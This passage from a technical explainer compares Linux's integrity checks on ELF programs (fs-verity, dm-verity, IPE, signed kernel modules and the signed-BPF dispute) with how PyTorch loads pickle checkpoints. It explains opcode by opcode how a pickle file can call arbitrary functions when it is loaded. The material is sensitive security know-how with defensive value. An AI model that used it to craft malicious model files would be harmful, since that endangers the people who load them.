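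IMA doesn't solve the problem of discarded pages, because it hashes a file again only if the kernel detects a change. The kernel doesn't detect one when a disk returns different bytes on a second read. In 2013, Goyal mentioned the missing page locks as one of the problems to solve before IMA could replace the ELF patches.

### Checking every block: fs-verity and dm-verity

fs-verity and dm-verity avoid the problem by checking data whenever the kernel reads it from storage. fs-verity protects individual files, and dm-verity protects a whole storage volume. Both use a hash tree.

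Suppose `greet` is 14,000 bytes long, so it takes up four blocks of 4,096 bytes, the last one padded with zeros. fs-verity computes a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of each block and stores the four hashes together in a separate block, whose own hash is the root hash. When `greet` first needs its second page of code, the kernel reads the third block of the file and hashes it. It compares the result with the third stored hash, and checks the block of stored hashes against the root hash if it hasn't already done so. If one bit of the page is wrong, the kernel doesn't let the program use the page and sends the process a signal that normally kills it. If the kernel discards the page and reads it again later, it repeats the check.

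The method also works for large volumes. One block holds 128 hashes, so a 1 GiB volume, with 262,144 data blocks, needs 2,048 blocks of hashes. Those 2,048 blocks need 16 more blocks of hashes, and those 16 need one more. The kernel computes at most four hashes to check any data block, and the tree makes the volume less than 1% larger. DigSig has to hash all of a program's segments before the program can start, but with this method the kernel checks pages only as the program uses them.

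If a rarely used page of `greet` is damaged, the program therefore starts normally, runs only correct code until it reaches that page, and then fails.

Any change to the data would make the tree out of date, so both systems make the data read-only. The user updates a file under fs-verity by replacing it, and the manufacturer usually updates a volume under dm-verity by supplying a new image of the whole volume.

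The root hash must come from a trusted source. With dm-verity, the software that sets up the volume at boot supplies it, and the kernel can require a valid signature on it. fs-verity combines the root hash with the file's size and a few settings to produce a digest that identifies the file, but the digest alone doesn't show that anyone approved the file. An intruder with enough privileges could replace `greet` with another program that has its own valid hash tree or none. Something else has to compare the digest with an approved one or require a signature on it.

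### IPE: deciding which files may run

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a Linux security module, a component that the kernel consults before sensitive operations. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, a policy can allow code to run if it comes from a dm-verity volume with a valid signature, or if its fs-verity digest matches a given value. A policy can also trust files from the initramfs, the temporary filesystem Linux uses while starting up, because the boot software has usually verified it already. IPE decides whether to allow the code when a program starts or a library loads, and dm-verity or fs-verity continues to check the pages afterwards.

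In an example from the documentation, a dynamically linked program's linker has started and tries to map `/deny/lib/libc.so.6`, a copy of the C library, as executable. No rule in the policy allows this file, so the default rule applies and the kernel returns a "permission denied" error. IPE also logs the process number, the file's path and the rule. In permissive mode, it would log the attempt without blocking it, so administrators can test a policy before they enforce it.

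To keep an intruder from replacing the policy with one that allows everything, IPE accepts a new policy only if its signature chains to a key the kernel trusts. An update must also have a higher version number than the policy it replaces, so that nobody can restore an older, weaker one.

IPE can't check code that a running program generates in memory, as web browsers do to speed up scripts, because there is no file to compare it with. It also doesn't protect against a malicious developer who has access to an approved signing key.

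### Kernel modules, Windows programs and Apple programs

A kernel module is code, often a driver, that a running kernel can load. Modules are ELF files, but the kernel has a separate loader for them, which does check for a signature. The signature comes after the ELF data and covers everything before it. The kernel copies the whole file into its own memory, verifies the signature, and only then reads the ELF headers and performs relocation. It uses the same copy throughout, so nobody can substitute a different file after the check.

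The signature covers the whole file, so a developer who strips debugging information from a signed module has to sign it again. Goyal wanted to avoid this by storing the signature in an ELF section.

How much protection a kernel module's signature gives depends on the kernel's settings. If the kernel requires signatures, it rejects unsigned modules. Otherwise it loads them and sets a flag to record this. Under either setting, it rejects a module whose signature doesn't match. So if the kernel doesn't require signatures, an intruder who changes a signed module can get it loaded by removing the signature.

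The Windows and Apple executable formats have a standard place for a signature. The header of a Windows executable can give the position of a table of signatures. By default, Windows runs ordinary programs even if they are unsigned, although it may show a warning for one that came from the internet. Its 64-bit versions require signatures on kernel drivers, and administrators can set a policy that requires them for other programs.

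Apple's format, Mach-O, can contain a signed list of hashes, one for each page, so the kernel can check pages as it reads them. iPhones run only code that has a valid signature from a source that Apple accepts. Macs with Apple's own processors require a signature on programs built for those processors, but it doesn't have to identify a signer. Apple's development tools automatically add signatures without a signer. Like a checksum, such a signature protects against accidental damage but not deliberate changes.

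### The dispute over signed BPF programs

BPF lets privileged users load small programs into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Before a program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier checks that it is safe, for example that it can't read memory it isn't allowed to access. Developers compile BPF programs into ELF files, but the kernel doesn't read these files. A library called libbpf usually reads them in an ordinary process and adjusts the program's instructions before passing them to the kernel.

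These adjustments make signing difficult. Suppose a program reads a value 16 bytes into a kernel data structure on the developer's machine, but 24 bytes into it on the user's. libbpf has to change the 16 to 24, so a signature on the original instructions no longer matches. The developer can't sign the adjusted version either, because it depends on a kernel the developer may never have seen. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* also lists adjustments that differ each time the program loads, such as filling in the numbers that identify maps, the areas of memory where BPF programs keep data.

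Linux 6.18 included a solution by KP Singh (Alden, 2025, *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*). The developer signs a small BPF program, called a loader, which needs no adjustment. The real program is in a map, and the loader contains the map's hash. The kernel verifies the loader's signature and starts the loader, which checks the map against the hash, adjusts the real program and loads it.

The kernel's security modules have to decide whether to allow the loader before it makes this comparison, while the real program is still unchecked. Blaise Boscaccy, a developer at Microsoft, proposed that the kernel verify the map as well. Paul Moore, who maintains the framework for security modules, supported the proposal, but Alexei Starovoitov, a BPF maintainer, rejected it in October 2025. Starovoitov compared Singh's design to a self-extracting archive, where one signature covers the whole archive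 and nobody expects separate signatures on the unpacked files. Another developer, James Bottomley, answered a similar comparison with kernel modules by saying that their loader is part of the kernel, whereas libbpf generates the BPF loaders outside it.

A correctly written loader rejects an altered program under either design. The argument was about whether administrators should have to rely on each loader being correct.

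Boscaccy had also been developing Hornet, a security module that would verify both the loader and its maps. Boscaccy (2025), in *[PATCH v2 security-next 1/4] security* wrote that Hornet was meant to let users ensure that all code running inside the kernel is signed. Moore accepted a later version into the code under test for a future kernel, over the objections of the BPF maintainers. In May 2026, Starovoitov (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next 00/13] Signed BPF + IPE Policies* wrote that Hornet still had a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, but Moore believed Boscaccy had fixed it.

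In June, Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what goes into Linux, told the developers to remove Hornet from the test code and wrote, "I'm not ever going to pull it". Moore (2026) replied that Hornet changed nothing in the BPF code and that administrators could turn it off, and asked how they were supposed to know whether a particular loader had a bug in its own check. Torvalds (2026) answered that he wasn't competent to choose between the two designs and had to go by the maintainers' opinions. He added that a security module has no reason to check whether a signature passed, since a program whose signature fails doesn't load. This is true of the loader's signature, but it doesn't answer Moore's question about the check inside the loader.

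Six days later Borkmann (2026), a BPF maintainer, proposed a change that did answer it. The patch, *bpf: Verify signed loader metadata at load time*, has the kernel verify one signature covering both the loader's instructions and the contents of its map before it consults the security modules. Borkmann acknowledged that under the existing scheme a reviewer had to take the loader apart to confirm that its check was present and correct. Borkmann also mentioned recent fixes that closed gaps in signed loaders, which suggests Moore's worry about bugs was reasonable. Moore (2026) welcomed the change, with some surprise, and said its basic scheme looked the same as one Boscaccy had proposed in 2025.

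The BPF maintainers merged the revised patches into their development tree on 8 July 2026, according to *[PATCH bpf-next v6 0/8] Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026). Borkmann's first version looked up the maps twice, once for the signature and again for the verifier. The merged version looks them up once, so nobody can substitute a different map between the two steps. The map must also be frozen, so ordinary processes can no longer write to it.

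The loader still adjusts the real program after the signature check, but it now works from data that the kernel has verified. Signatures remain optional, but the kernel records whether a program has a valid one, and a security module can use that record to block unsigned programs. According to the documentation, IPE could enforce such a rule but doesn't yet.

### Why most distributions run unsigned programs

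Linux distributions generally sign their packages, the archives that deliver programs to users. The package manager verifies the signature when it installs a program, but this doesn't protect against later changes to the installed files. To check a program each time it runs, the kernel needs a signature or trusted hash for the individual file.

Edge reported in 2017 that distributions weren't supplying signatures for individual files. Garrett was working on a way to include them in Debian's packages, and IBM had written patches for RPM, the package format that Fedora uses. Garrett preferred to add the signatures after the build, because build machines have to run all sorts of code, which makes them a bad place to keep a private key. Fedora has since begun to ship these signatures, but a standard installation doesn't require them. The kernel's documentation on IPE still describes most files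 inside packages as unsigned.

Signatures from the distribution wouldn't cover everything people run, either. A programmer creates a new executable each time they compile `greet`, and a kernel that accepted only signed files would refuse to start it. The programmer could keep a signing key on the machine, but an intruder might use it to sign malicious programs. Garrett suggested letting unsigned programs run with restricted access to the network and to sensitive files, and requiring signatures only for programs that need more.

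Users also install software from many sources and don't all trust the same ones. IPE requires a fixed set of trusted authorities, so it suits devices whose owner chooses all the software, such as firewall appliances. According to its documentation, IPE is "a long-way off" for general-purpose computers. Android phones and Chromebooks run Linux and use dm-verity for their system software, which the manufacturer builds and updates as a complete image. On an ordinary Linux computer, the package manager changes system files one package at a time, and the owner can replace any of them.

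## How a pickle model file is loaded

Most of the kernel's checks on programs don't cover pickle files. When someone loads a model, Python is already running, and a system such as IPE has already approved the Python program and its libraries. The kernel treats the model as a data file that an approved program reads. Python, rather than the processor, interprets any instructions in it.

### Why Python needed such a flexible format

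Suppose a Python program has a list `a` and a second list, `[a, a]`. Changing `a` changes both entries in the second list, because they are the same object. JSON can't record this, so saving the second list as JSON writes the contents of `a` twice, and loading it produces two separate copies. JSON can also represent only some of Python's built-in types and, by default, no classes that programmers define.

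Python has another format of its own, marshal, mainly for storing compiled code. It can't save instances of programmers' own classes either, and Python's developers may change it between versions. But they promise in Python's documentation that new versions will still read old pickles, apart from some differences between Python 2 and 3 that the programmer must handle.

Some objects can't be saved as plain values. The documentation's example is a class named `TextReader`, which reads a text file line by line and numbers the lines. An open file is a connection to the operating system, so the class saves only the file's name and the current line number. When a program loads the pickle, the class's own code reopens the text file and skips to the saved line. In the example, a reader that had returned two lines before it was saved returns `3: Goodbye!` after it is loaded.

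Pickle lets each class define how its objects are rebuilt, so it can save objects of classes that its designers didn't know about. A loader couldn't restore a `TextReader` without running some of that class's code.

As with functions, a pickle stores a class's name but not its code. According to the documentation, this is deliberate, so that programmers can fix bugs in a class and still load objects they saved earlier. It also means the same file can run different code on two machines with different versions of a library.

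### A stack and a stream of opcodes

The comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This machine carries out the file's instructions, called opcodes, in order and once each, until it reaches one named `STOP`. An opcode is one byte long, and an argument such as a number or text may follow it.

The machine keeps objects on a stack and in a memo. Most of its work happens on the stack, where opcodes add and remove objects at the top. The memo is a numbered store from which later opcodes can fetch an object again. To rebuild `[a, a]`, the machine builds `a` once, stores it in the memo and fetches it for the second entry. The result is the object on top of the stack at `STOP`.

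According to the same comments, the machine is "for the most part" very simple, with no loops, conditions, arithmetic or function calls. The qualification is needed because a pickle can't define a function but can call functions that Python can import, and those may contain loops and conditions.

There are 68 opcodes, partly because each of the format's six versions, called protocols 0 to 5, can add opcodes but can't remove them or change their meaning. Protocol 0 had two opcodes for writing an integer, protocol 1 added three more and protocol 2 another two. The opcodes that import and call functions date from protocol 0, so Python can't drop them without making old files unreadable.

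### Opcodes that import, call and alter

Most opcodes only create numbers, text and lists, or move objects between the stack and the memo. Python 3.15's disassembler, a tool that lists a pickle's opcodes, puts 11 others in a group named `op_call`:

| Job | Opcodes | What the pickle machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Import a callable | `GLOBAL`, `STACK_GLOBAL`, `EXT1`, `EXT2`, `EXT4` | Finds a function or class and puts it on the stack |
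| Call it | `REDUCE`, `NEWOBJ`, `NEWOBJ_EX`, `OBJ`, `INST` | Calls a function or class with arguments from the stack, and puts the result there |
| Alter an object | `BUILD` | Gives an existing object its saved data |

With `GLOBAL`, the names of the module (a file of Python code) and the callable follow the opcode. `STACK_GLOBAL` takes the two names from the stack, and the `EXT` opcodes use a number from a registry of well-known names. All of them use a method named `find_class`, which finds functions as well as classes. If Python hasn't yet loaded the module, `find_class` imports it. Importing a module normally runs its top-level code, so some code can run before the pickle calls anything.

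`REDUCE` calls whatever callable is on the stack. `NEWOBJ` calls only a class's `__new__` method, which creates an instance. Kellas and colleagues describe `NEWOBJ` as allocating an object and `REDUCE` as invoking a function. The older `INST` opcode imports a class and calls it in one step.

`BUILD` can run code too. If the object has a `__setstate__` method, as `TextReader` does, `BUILD` calls it with the saved data. Otherwise it sets the object's attributes directly. The opcodes that add items to lists and dictionaries can also run a class's code, because if the object belongs to a custom list or dictionary class, they call the methods that class defines.

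Loading a pickle usually skips `__init__`, the method that sets up a new object in ordinary Python code. Instead, it creates an empty instance and fills in the attributes from the file. A pickle could therefore produce an object with a width of −5 even if the class's `__init__` rejects negative widths.

### What `__reduce__` writes into the file

A class can specify how to rebuild its objects through a method named `__reduce__`. Here is a small example, from an imaginary module named `intervals`:

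```python
class Interval:
    def __init__(self, low, high):
        self.low = low
        self.high = high

    def __reduce__(self):
        return (Interval, (self.low, self.high))
```

The `__reduce__` method returns a callable and its arguments. When a program saves `Interval(3, 8)`, Python runs `__reduce__` and turns the result into opcodes. Leaving out the memo, these are `GLOBAL` with the names `intervals` and `Interval`, opcodes for 3 and 8, an opcode that combines the two numbers into an argument list, and `REDUCE`. During loading, the pickle machine only follows these opcodes. Python doesn't run `__reduce__` then, and the method isn't stored in the file.

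`__reduce__` can return up to six items:

1. The callable, for which Python writes an import opcode.
2. The arguments, followed by `REDUCE`.
3. The object's remaining data, followed by `BUILD`.
4. Items to append, if the object works like a list.
5. Pairs of keys and values to add, if it works like a dictionary.
6. Another callable, which sets the object's data in place of `BUILD`.

The callable in the first item doesn't have to be the object's own class. Kellas and colleagues give an example of a library whose `Tensor` class returns a function named `read_weights_to_tensor` and the name of a file. For that object, the pickle stores the names of the function and the file instead of the weights, and loading the pickle calls the function to read the weights from that file.

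A call in a pickle is not suspicious in itself, because calls are common even in pickles of simple data. In a sample in Python's source code, a program saves the three bytes `abc` with protocol 0. Opcodes for bytes were only added in protocol 3, so the file contains the text `abc` and a call to a function named `encode`, which turns text into bytes.

### An OrderedDict, opcode by opcode

An `OrderedDict` is a Python dictionary that keeps its entries in order. PyTorch uses one to hold a model's arrays under their names. For example, a program might save an `OrderedDict` in which `weight` is 1 and `bias` is 0, both plain integers. *Source code for torch.serialization* lists protocol 2 as PyTorch's default, and with that protocol the pickle is 64 bytes long. The dictionary's `__reduce__` method supplies the class, an empty argument list and the two pairs.

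In the table, the top of the stack is on the right, and positions count from 0.

| Position | Opcode | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `PROTO 2` | Notes the protocol | empty |
| 2 | `GLOBAL collections OrderedDict` | Imports the class from the module `collections` | class `OrderedDict` |
| 27 | `BINPUT 0` | Stores the class in the memo as number 0 | class `OrderedDict` |
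| 29 | `EMPTY_TUPLE` | Adds an empty argument list | class `OrderedDict`, `()` |
| 30 | `REDUCE` | Calls the class with no arguments | `OrderedDict()` |
| 31 | `BINPUT 1` | Stores the new object in the memo as number 1 | `OrderedDict()` |
| 33 | `MARK` | Adds a marker | `OrderedDict()`, marker |
| 34 | `BINUNICODE weight` | Adds the text | `OrderedDict()`, marker, `weight` |
| 45 | `BINPUT 2` | Stores the text in the memo as number 2 | `OrderedDict()`, marker, `weight` |
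| 47 | `BININT1 1` | Adds the number | `OrderedDict()`, marker, `weight`, 1 |
| 49 | `BINUNICODE bias` | Adds the text | `OrderedDict()`, marker, `weight`, 1, `bias` |
| 58 | `BINPUT 3` | Stores the text in the memo as number 3 | `OrderedDict()`, marker, `weight`, 1, `bias` |
| 60 | `BININT1 0` | Adds the number | `OrderedDict()`, marker, `weight`, 1, `bias`, 0 |
| 62 | `SETITEMS` | Adds everything above the marker to the dictionary, in pairs | `OrderedDict` with `weight` 1 and `bias` 0 |
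| 63 | `STOP` | Removes the finished object and returns it | empty |

Nothing in this file fetches an object from the memo, so the four `BINPUT` opcodes are unnecessary. Python writes them in case the same object comes up again later. A function in its `pickletools` module removes them, which shortens the file to 56 bytes.

The call happens at position 30, before the machine has read either of the names or numbers. If a failed download had cut the file off just after that byte, the machine would still have made the call, and only then reported an error. It doesn't first check that the whole file is well formed. The comments in Python's source code list a verifier for this under "Other ideas" and note that the disassembler already does much of this checking. For example, it checks that no opcode tries to take more objects from the stack than the stack holds.

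### From a constructor to any function

At position 30, `REDUCE` called the harmless constructor `OrderedDict` only because that name was in the file. The same instruction can call any function that Python can import, with all the permissions of the user who loads the file.

The function must already exist on the user's machine, but Python's standard library includes functions that delete files and start other programs, because ordinary programs need them. Whoever writes the file also chooses the arguments. They can write the opcodes directly as bytes, without defining a class with a `__reduce__` method, because the pickle machine runs opcodes the same way however they were produced.

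Python's pickle documentation therefore opens with a warning that includes the sentence "Only unpickle data you trust." The warning also covers data that someone could have tampered with, so a file from a trustworthy author can still be unsafe if it passed through an untrustworthy server.

Inspecting a pickle requires the same caution, because `python -m pickle` loads a file to display its contents. For files from untrusted sources, the documentation recommends `python -m pickletools` because it disassembles the file into a list of opcodes without executing them.

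Pickle used to check what it called. In Python 2.2 and earlier, `REDUCE` called a function only if it had been registered as a safe constructor or marked as safe for unpickling, but it accepted classes without either. Comments in Python's source code still describe this check, though the programmer who wrote the description was unsure why `REDUCE` made it. `INST` checked some classes for the mark, but it tested only whether the mark existed, so it accepted a mark with the value "false". `OBJ`, which is nearly equivalent to `INST`, didn't check for the mark at all. The comments describe the flaws in `INST` and `OBJ` as bugs.

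Python 2.3, released in 2003, removed all these tests, and its developers gave up "any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. According to the comments, nobody had done a security analysis good enough to guarantee safety, and no use for pickle justified the effort. That was a reasonable judgement when people mostly loaded their own files. Sites where millions of people download pickled models from strangers appeared more than a decade later.

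### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

A checkpoint is a file in which a program saves a model's state. PyTorch's documentation lists the contents of the ZIP archive that `torch.save` creates:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | The pickle instructions |
| `byteorder` | The word `little` or `big`, for the order in which the saving machine stores the bytes of a number |
| `data/0`, `data/1` and so on | Blocks of raw numbers, one file for each |
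| `version` | A version number that the loader can use |

The archive is uncompressed, and PyTorch adds padding so that each file's data starts at a multiple of 64 bytes. PyTorch calls an array a tensor and a block of raw numbers a storage. For some types of hardware, PyTorch puts the numbers in the pickle itself, so the archive may have no `data` folder.

PyTorch's example saves a small layer with three inputs, and its `data.pkl` describes an `OrderedDict` of five tensors. Four of them hold three 4-byte numbers each, and the fifth holds an 8-byte counter. The storages total 4 × 12 + 8 = 56 bytes, much less than the pickle that describes them. In a large language model, the storages take up many gigabytes and the pickle is short by comparison.

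The pickle refers to numbers outside it by using a persistent ID, a label for an object that the pickle doesn't contain. When the pickle machine reaches a persistent ID, it passes it to `persistent_load`, a function supplied by the program that loads the file. PyTorch's version reads the matching storage from the archive. For `weight` in the example, the label specifies a storage of 4-byte numbers, the file `data/0`, the device where the tensor was (such as the main processor or a graphics card), and a length of 3.

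A call then turns the storage into a tensor. The restricted loader's list of approved callables, in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, includes `OrderedDict` and functions whose names start with `_rebuild`. An ordinary checkpoint uses these to rebuild its tensors. The five-tensor example needs at least six calls, one for the `OrderedDict` and one for each tensor, so even a harmless checkpoint with hundreds of tensors makes hundreds of calls.

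The arguments to the rebuilding function include the tensor's starting position in the storage, its size, and its stride, which is the distance from one element to the next. With these, the tensor of the numbers 1 to 9 and the view of the even ones still share one storage of nine numbers after loading. The first tensor starts at position 0 and has nine elements with a stride of 1. The view starts at position 1 and has four elements with a stride of 2, so it consists of positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, which hold 2, 4, 6 and 8.

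PyTorch saves a tensor's whole storage, which can include values outside the tensor. In another of its examples, a program slices the first five values from a 999-value tensor and saves the slice. The file contains all 999 values because the slice and the original tensor use the same storage. Anyone who shares the file also shares the other 994 values. Copying the five values into a new tensor before saving avoids this.

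### What `torch.load` does

PyTorch's source code shows the order in which `torch.load` opens a checkpoint and returns the object inside:

1. It chooses a pickle machine, by default the restricted one in recent versions.
2. It opens the file and compares the first four bytes with the signature of a ZIP archive.
3. It opens the archive and looks for a file named `constants.pkl`. This would indicate TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's program along with its numbers, and `torch.load` would pass the archive to a different loader.
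4. It reads `byteorder`, if the archive has one, and stops with an error unless the content is `little` or `big`.
5. It reads the whole of `data.pkl` into memory.
6. It runs the pickle machine on those bytes. This is the first step in which the file can cause a call.
7. It checks any sparse tensors, which store only some of their values along with the positions where they belong.
8. It returns the object.

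During step 6, PyTorch reads each storage when the pickle machine reaches its persistent ID. `persistent_load` checks that the label describes a storage, then calculates how many bytes to read. It keeps the storage in a table so that another tensor can share it. If the checkpoint comes from a machine with the opposite byte order, PyTorch reverses the bytes of each number.

In a checkpoint like the one above, the first call creates the `OrderedDict`. By then, `torch.load` has checked the file's first four bytes, opened the archive and read the byte order (`little`). It hasn't yet read any of the model's numbers or inspected the finished model.

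The sparse-tensor check in step 7 runs after the last call. The check that the file contains the right model runs later still, when the program normally passes the returned `OrderedDict` to `load_state_dict`. This function compares the names in the dictionary with those the model expects and, in PyTorch's example, reports `All keys matched successfully`. A file that triggered a hostile call in step 6 could still contain a working model and pass both checks.

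PyTorch also has a mode for examining a checkpoint's tensors, such as their names and shapes, without loading their numbers. This mode skips the storages but still runs the pickle machine on `data.pkl`, because that file's instructions contain the names and shapes.

Checkpoints from before version 1.6 usually aren't ZIP archives, and `torch.load` handles them with older code. PyTorch's source code shows that these files also begin with a magic number, but it is stored as a pickle. The loader runs the pickle machine on the start of the file to get the number, then compares it with the expected one. If they differ, the loader reports `Invalid magic number; corrupt file?`, but the opcodes at the start of the file have already run.

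### The ZIP checksum

Unlike a sum of letters, the CRC-32 checksums in a checkpoint's ZIP archive depend on the letters' order, and they reliably reveal small accidental changes. For example, changing `hello` to `Hello` changes the CRC-32 from `3610a686` to `f7d18982`.

The checksums in a ZIP archive do not protect against someone who changes `data.pkl` on purpose. Ordinary ZIP software updates the checksum automatically when someone replaces a file in the archive.

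Unlike a cryptographic hash, a CRC-32 can't reliably detect deliberate tampering, even if the original value comes from a trusted source. The arithmetic is easy to reverse, so someone who can freely choose four bytes of a file can give the file any CRC-32 they like.

PyTorch doesn't use the checksum even to detect accidental damage. In 2020, PyTorch's *Fix some bugs with zipfile serialization* turned off the CRC-32 checks on reading, because PyTorch's ZIP library had reported a wrong checksum where the standard tools `zipinfo` and `unzip` gave a different result. Damage to a storage can therefore go unnoticed. For example, the number 1 in the `weight` tensor takes up 32 bits, and if a faulty disk flips the second bit, the model still loads without an error, but with infinity in place of the 1.

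## What the two loaders share and where they differ

The table below compares `greet`, the small ELF program, with a PyTorch checkpoint that a user loads through the ordinary pickle machine instead of the restricted one.

| | `greet` | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the instructions? | The program's author, as machine code in the file. The makers of its libraries add theirs. | The file's author writes the opcodes. The functions they call are already on the user's machine. |
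| What executes them? | The processor | The pickle machine, which is part of Python |
| When can the author's first choice of code run? | After the kernel has mapped the program | At the first opcode that imports or calls something |
| What has the loader checked by then? | The magic number, file type, processor and program headers | The ZIP signature, the byte order and the opcodes so far |
| Whose permissions does the code have? | Those of the user who starts the program, or of the file's owner if the file is set up that way | Those of the process that loads the file |
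| What did the user expect? | A program would run | A model would load |

### The shared design

Both files control how they are loaded. `greet` specifies where its segments go in memory, which dynamic linker to start, which libraries to find and which addresses to correct. A checkpoint's `data.pkl` specifies which modules to import, which functions to call and which blocks of numbers to read. Each loader does what a well-formed file specifies, regardless of who wrote it.

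Both loaders also ignore bytes they don't need. According to Python's documentation, the pickle machine ignores anything after the end of the pickled object. The kernel does much the same with data outside an ELF file's segments. Adding a sentence to the end of `greet` or a plain pickle file would change the file's hash but not how it loads, so a successful load doesn't show that a file is intact.

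### A program people mean to run

People start `greet` to run its author's code. If that code is malicious, they were wrong about the author. Someone who loads a malicious checkpoint may also have been wrong about what kind of file it was. Digregorio and colleagues point out that publishers often advertise shared models as ready to use, which attracts people with little technical background. These users are unlikely to know that a model can call functions.

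The two loaders also differ in what memory the file's code can reach. When the kernel starts `greet`, it releases the memory of the program that previously occupied the process. A function called by a pickle runs inside the program that is loading the model, so it can reach anything that program has in memory, such as a database password. The closest ELF equivalent is `dlopen`, which also loads code into a running program, but a programmer who calls it knows that the library contains code.

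### Before loading or during it

The kernel finishes mapping `greet` before any of the author's code runs. If a download of `greet` stops after 8,192 bytes, part of the code and all the variables are missing. The kernel gets an error when it tries to write zeros after the missing variables, and it kills the process before any of the file's instructions run.

The pickle loader, in contrast, makes the call in the 64-byte pickle of an `OrderedDict` at position 30, even if the rest of the file is missing. (A truncated PyTorch archive would usually fail earlier, because a ZIP file's index is at the end.) *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which malicious code added at the front of a model file runs while the developer is still loading the model.

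This difference matters more for accidents than for attacks, because a hostile author can supply a complete ELF file that passes the kernel's tests and then runs. After the kernel maps the file, the dynamic linker may also call resolver functions from it during relocation, so code in the file can run before loading finishes.

`torch.load` has all of `data.pkl` in memory before it starts the pickle machine, so it could examine every opcode before executing any. The pickle format doesn't require it to.

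### Relocation data as a program

Loading either file involves interpretation. A pickle file contains instructions for an interpreter, while an ELF file contains machine code for a processor and relocation entries that the dynamic linker interprets.

Shapiro, Bratus and Smith (2013), in *“Weird Machines” in ELF*, showed that these entries, together with the table of names and addresses they refer to, can express any computation. Their compiler, Cobbler, translates programs from a tiny programming language into well-formed relocation entries and adds them to an existing ELF file. The dynamic linker then carries out the computation as part of its normal work. Cobbler uses only three of the 37 relocation types defined for x86-64 processors, and leaves out the language's input and output instructions.

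Pickle's designers meant it to call functions, but nobody seems to have meant the dynamic linker to be a general-purpose computer. The two loaders also have nearly opposite abilities. The pickle machine has no arithmetic or loops of its own and relies on the functions it calls for both. Relocation entries can do arithmetic and, with some ingenuity, loop, but the only functions they call are resolvers.

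This gives most attackers no new power, since anyone who can edit the relocation entries in `greet` can normally edit its code too.

Shapiro and colleagues warn against measuring danger by the ability to perform any possible computation, because attackers rarely need that much. Their finding matters mainly to defenders who inspect or sign only a program's code. They describe a tool that signs certain sections, which it finds by name, but not the data that describes where those sections are. A signature over all the loadable segments, as in Goyal's patches, normally covers the relocation entries too.

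### What the kernel can see

The processor runs code from `greet` only if the page it is on has execute permission, and only the kernel can grant that. According to the Linux kernel documentation, IPE therefore enforces its policy automatically at four system calls: `execve` and `execveat`, which start programs; `mmap`, which maps files into memory; and `mprotect`, which changes the permissions of memory a process already has.

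A pickle never needs execute permission, because Python's machine code carries out the pickle's opcodes. *Closing the script execution control gap* (2024), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes the general problem that the kernel can control access only to resources it manages, while interpreters have no information about the system's security policy.

Python scripts have the same problem. If a user types `./hello.py`, the kernel opens the script itself, so IPE can check it. If the user types `python hello.py`, the kernel checks and starts Python, which then reads the script as text without IPE checking it. IPE's documentation lists this as a limitation. Models are always loaded the second way, because users don't run a checkpoint directly.

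IPE still limits what a hostile pickle can do. If the pickle calls a function that starts a downloaded ELF program, the kernel checks that program and can refuse to run it. But a pickle can also delete the user's files with a function from Python's standard library, which requires no unapproved machine code.

An administrator could configure IMA to check files when a program reads them as well as when it executes them. But the kernel can't distinguish model files from other data, so the administrator would have to sign everything that Python reads or identify the models some other way, such as by keeping them on a separate volume.

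Linux developers were discussing these limits long before people shared models as pickles. When DigSig's developers announced version 1.5 in 2006, Arjan van de Ven asked whether it would stop people from writing their own ELF loader in Perl. Drepper (2006) replied in *Release Digsig 1.5* that signed programs can't prevent every kind of code loading in ordinary processes. Drepper had also worked on signed programs but had given up, and thought they were a complete solution only for a few kinds of machine, such as embedded devices.

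### Asking the kernel first

Linux 6.14, released in 2025, lets an interpreter request the check that the kernel would otherwise skip. Salaün (2024), in *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, gives the aim as making `./script.py` and `python script.py` subject to the same restrictions. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes how an interpreter should do this:

1. It opens the script.
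2. It calls `execveat` on the open file with a flag named `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. Using the open file instead of its path prevents anyone from substituting another file in between.
3. The kernel decides whether it would allow the file to run. It considers the file's permissions, whether the filesystem allows execution, and the rules of security modules such as IPE, but not the file's format.
4. The kernel returns zero if the answer is yes and an error if it is no. It doesn't start anything.
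5. The interpreter runs the script or refuses to.

The last step depends on two process settings, both off by default. With `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` on, the interpreter should refuse any file that fails the check. With `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` on, it should refuse commands typed by a user. With both off, it should still request the check but ignore the result, so that administrators can find out which scripts would fail before turning on enforcement.

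The kernel can't force an interpreter to do any of this. Jeff Xu, a developer at Google, objected that a program could open a file and map it into executable memory without requesting a check from the kernel. Steve Dower, a Python core developer, replied that this was true only if the program had itself escaped the check. "Once arbitrary code is running, all bets are off," wrote Dower (2024), whose example of a trivial way around the system was a Python interpreter that doesn't make the request. The scheme therefore depends on administrators approving only interpreters that check everything they execute.

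### Would it work for pickle?

According to the documentation, interpreters should check all files that contain executable code "from the point of view of the interpreter". It covers scripts and libraries but doesn't mention pickle. A pickle seems to fit the description because the pickle machine executes its opcodes, so a model loader could request this check before running the first opcode. This is an inference from the wording, and the kernel's developers haven't proposed it.

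If a loader did this, the kernel would reject almost every existing checkpoint until somebody marked it as executable, because downloaded files normally have no execute permission. Scripts have the same problem, which is one reason why enforcement is optional.

The pickle also may not be in a file. Python's pickle machine accepts bytes in memory, which a program may have just received over a network, and those bytes have no permissions or signature for the kernel to look up. Salaün thinks a secure system should forbid a similar case, in which one program passes the text of a script directly to Python, because there is no reliable way to identify where the script came from.

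A file could change after it is checked. Linux blocks writes to a running program's file, but not to a script that has passed the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` test. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (Salaün, 2025) proposed a flag to block these writes too. A model loader would need the same protection, or would have to copy the file somewhere safe before requesting the check.

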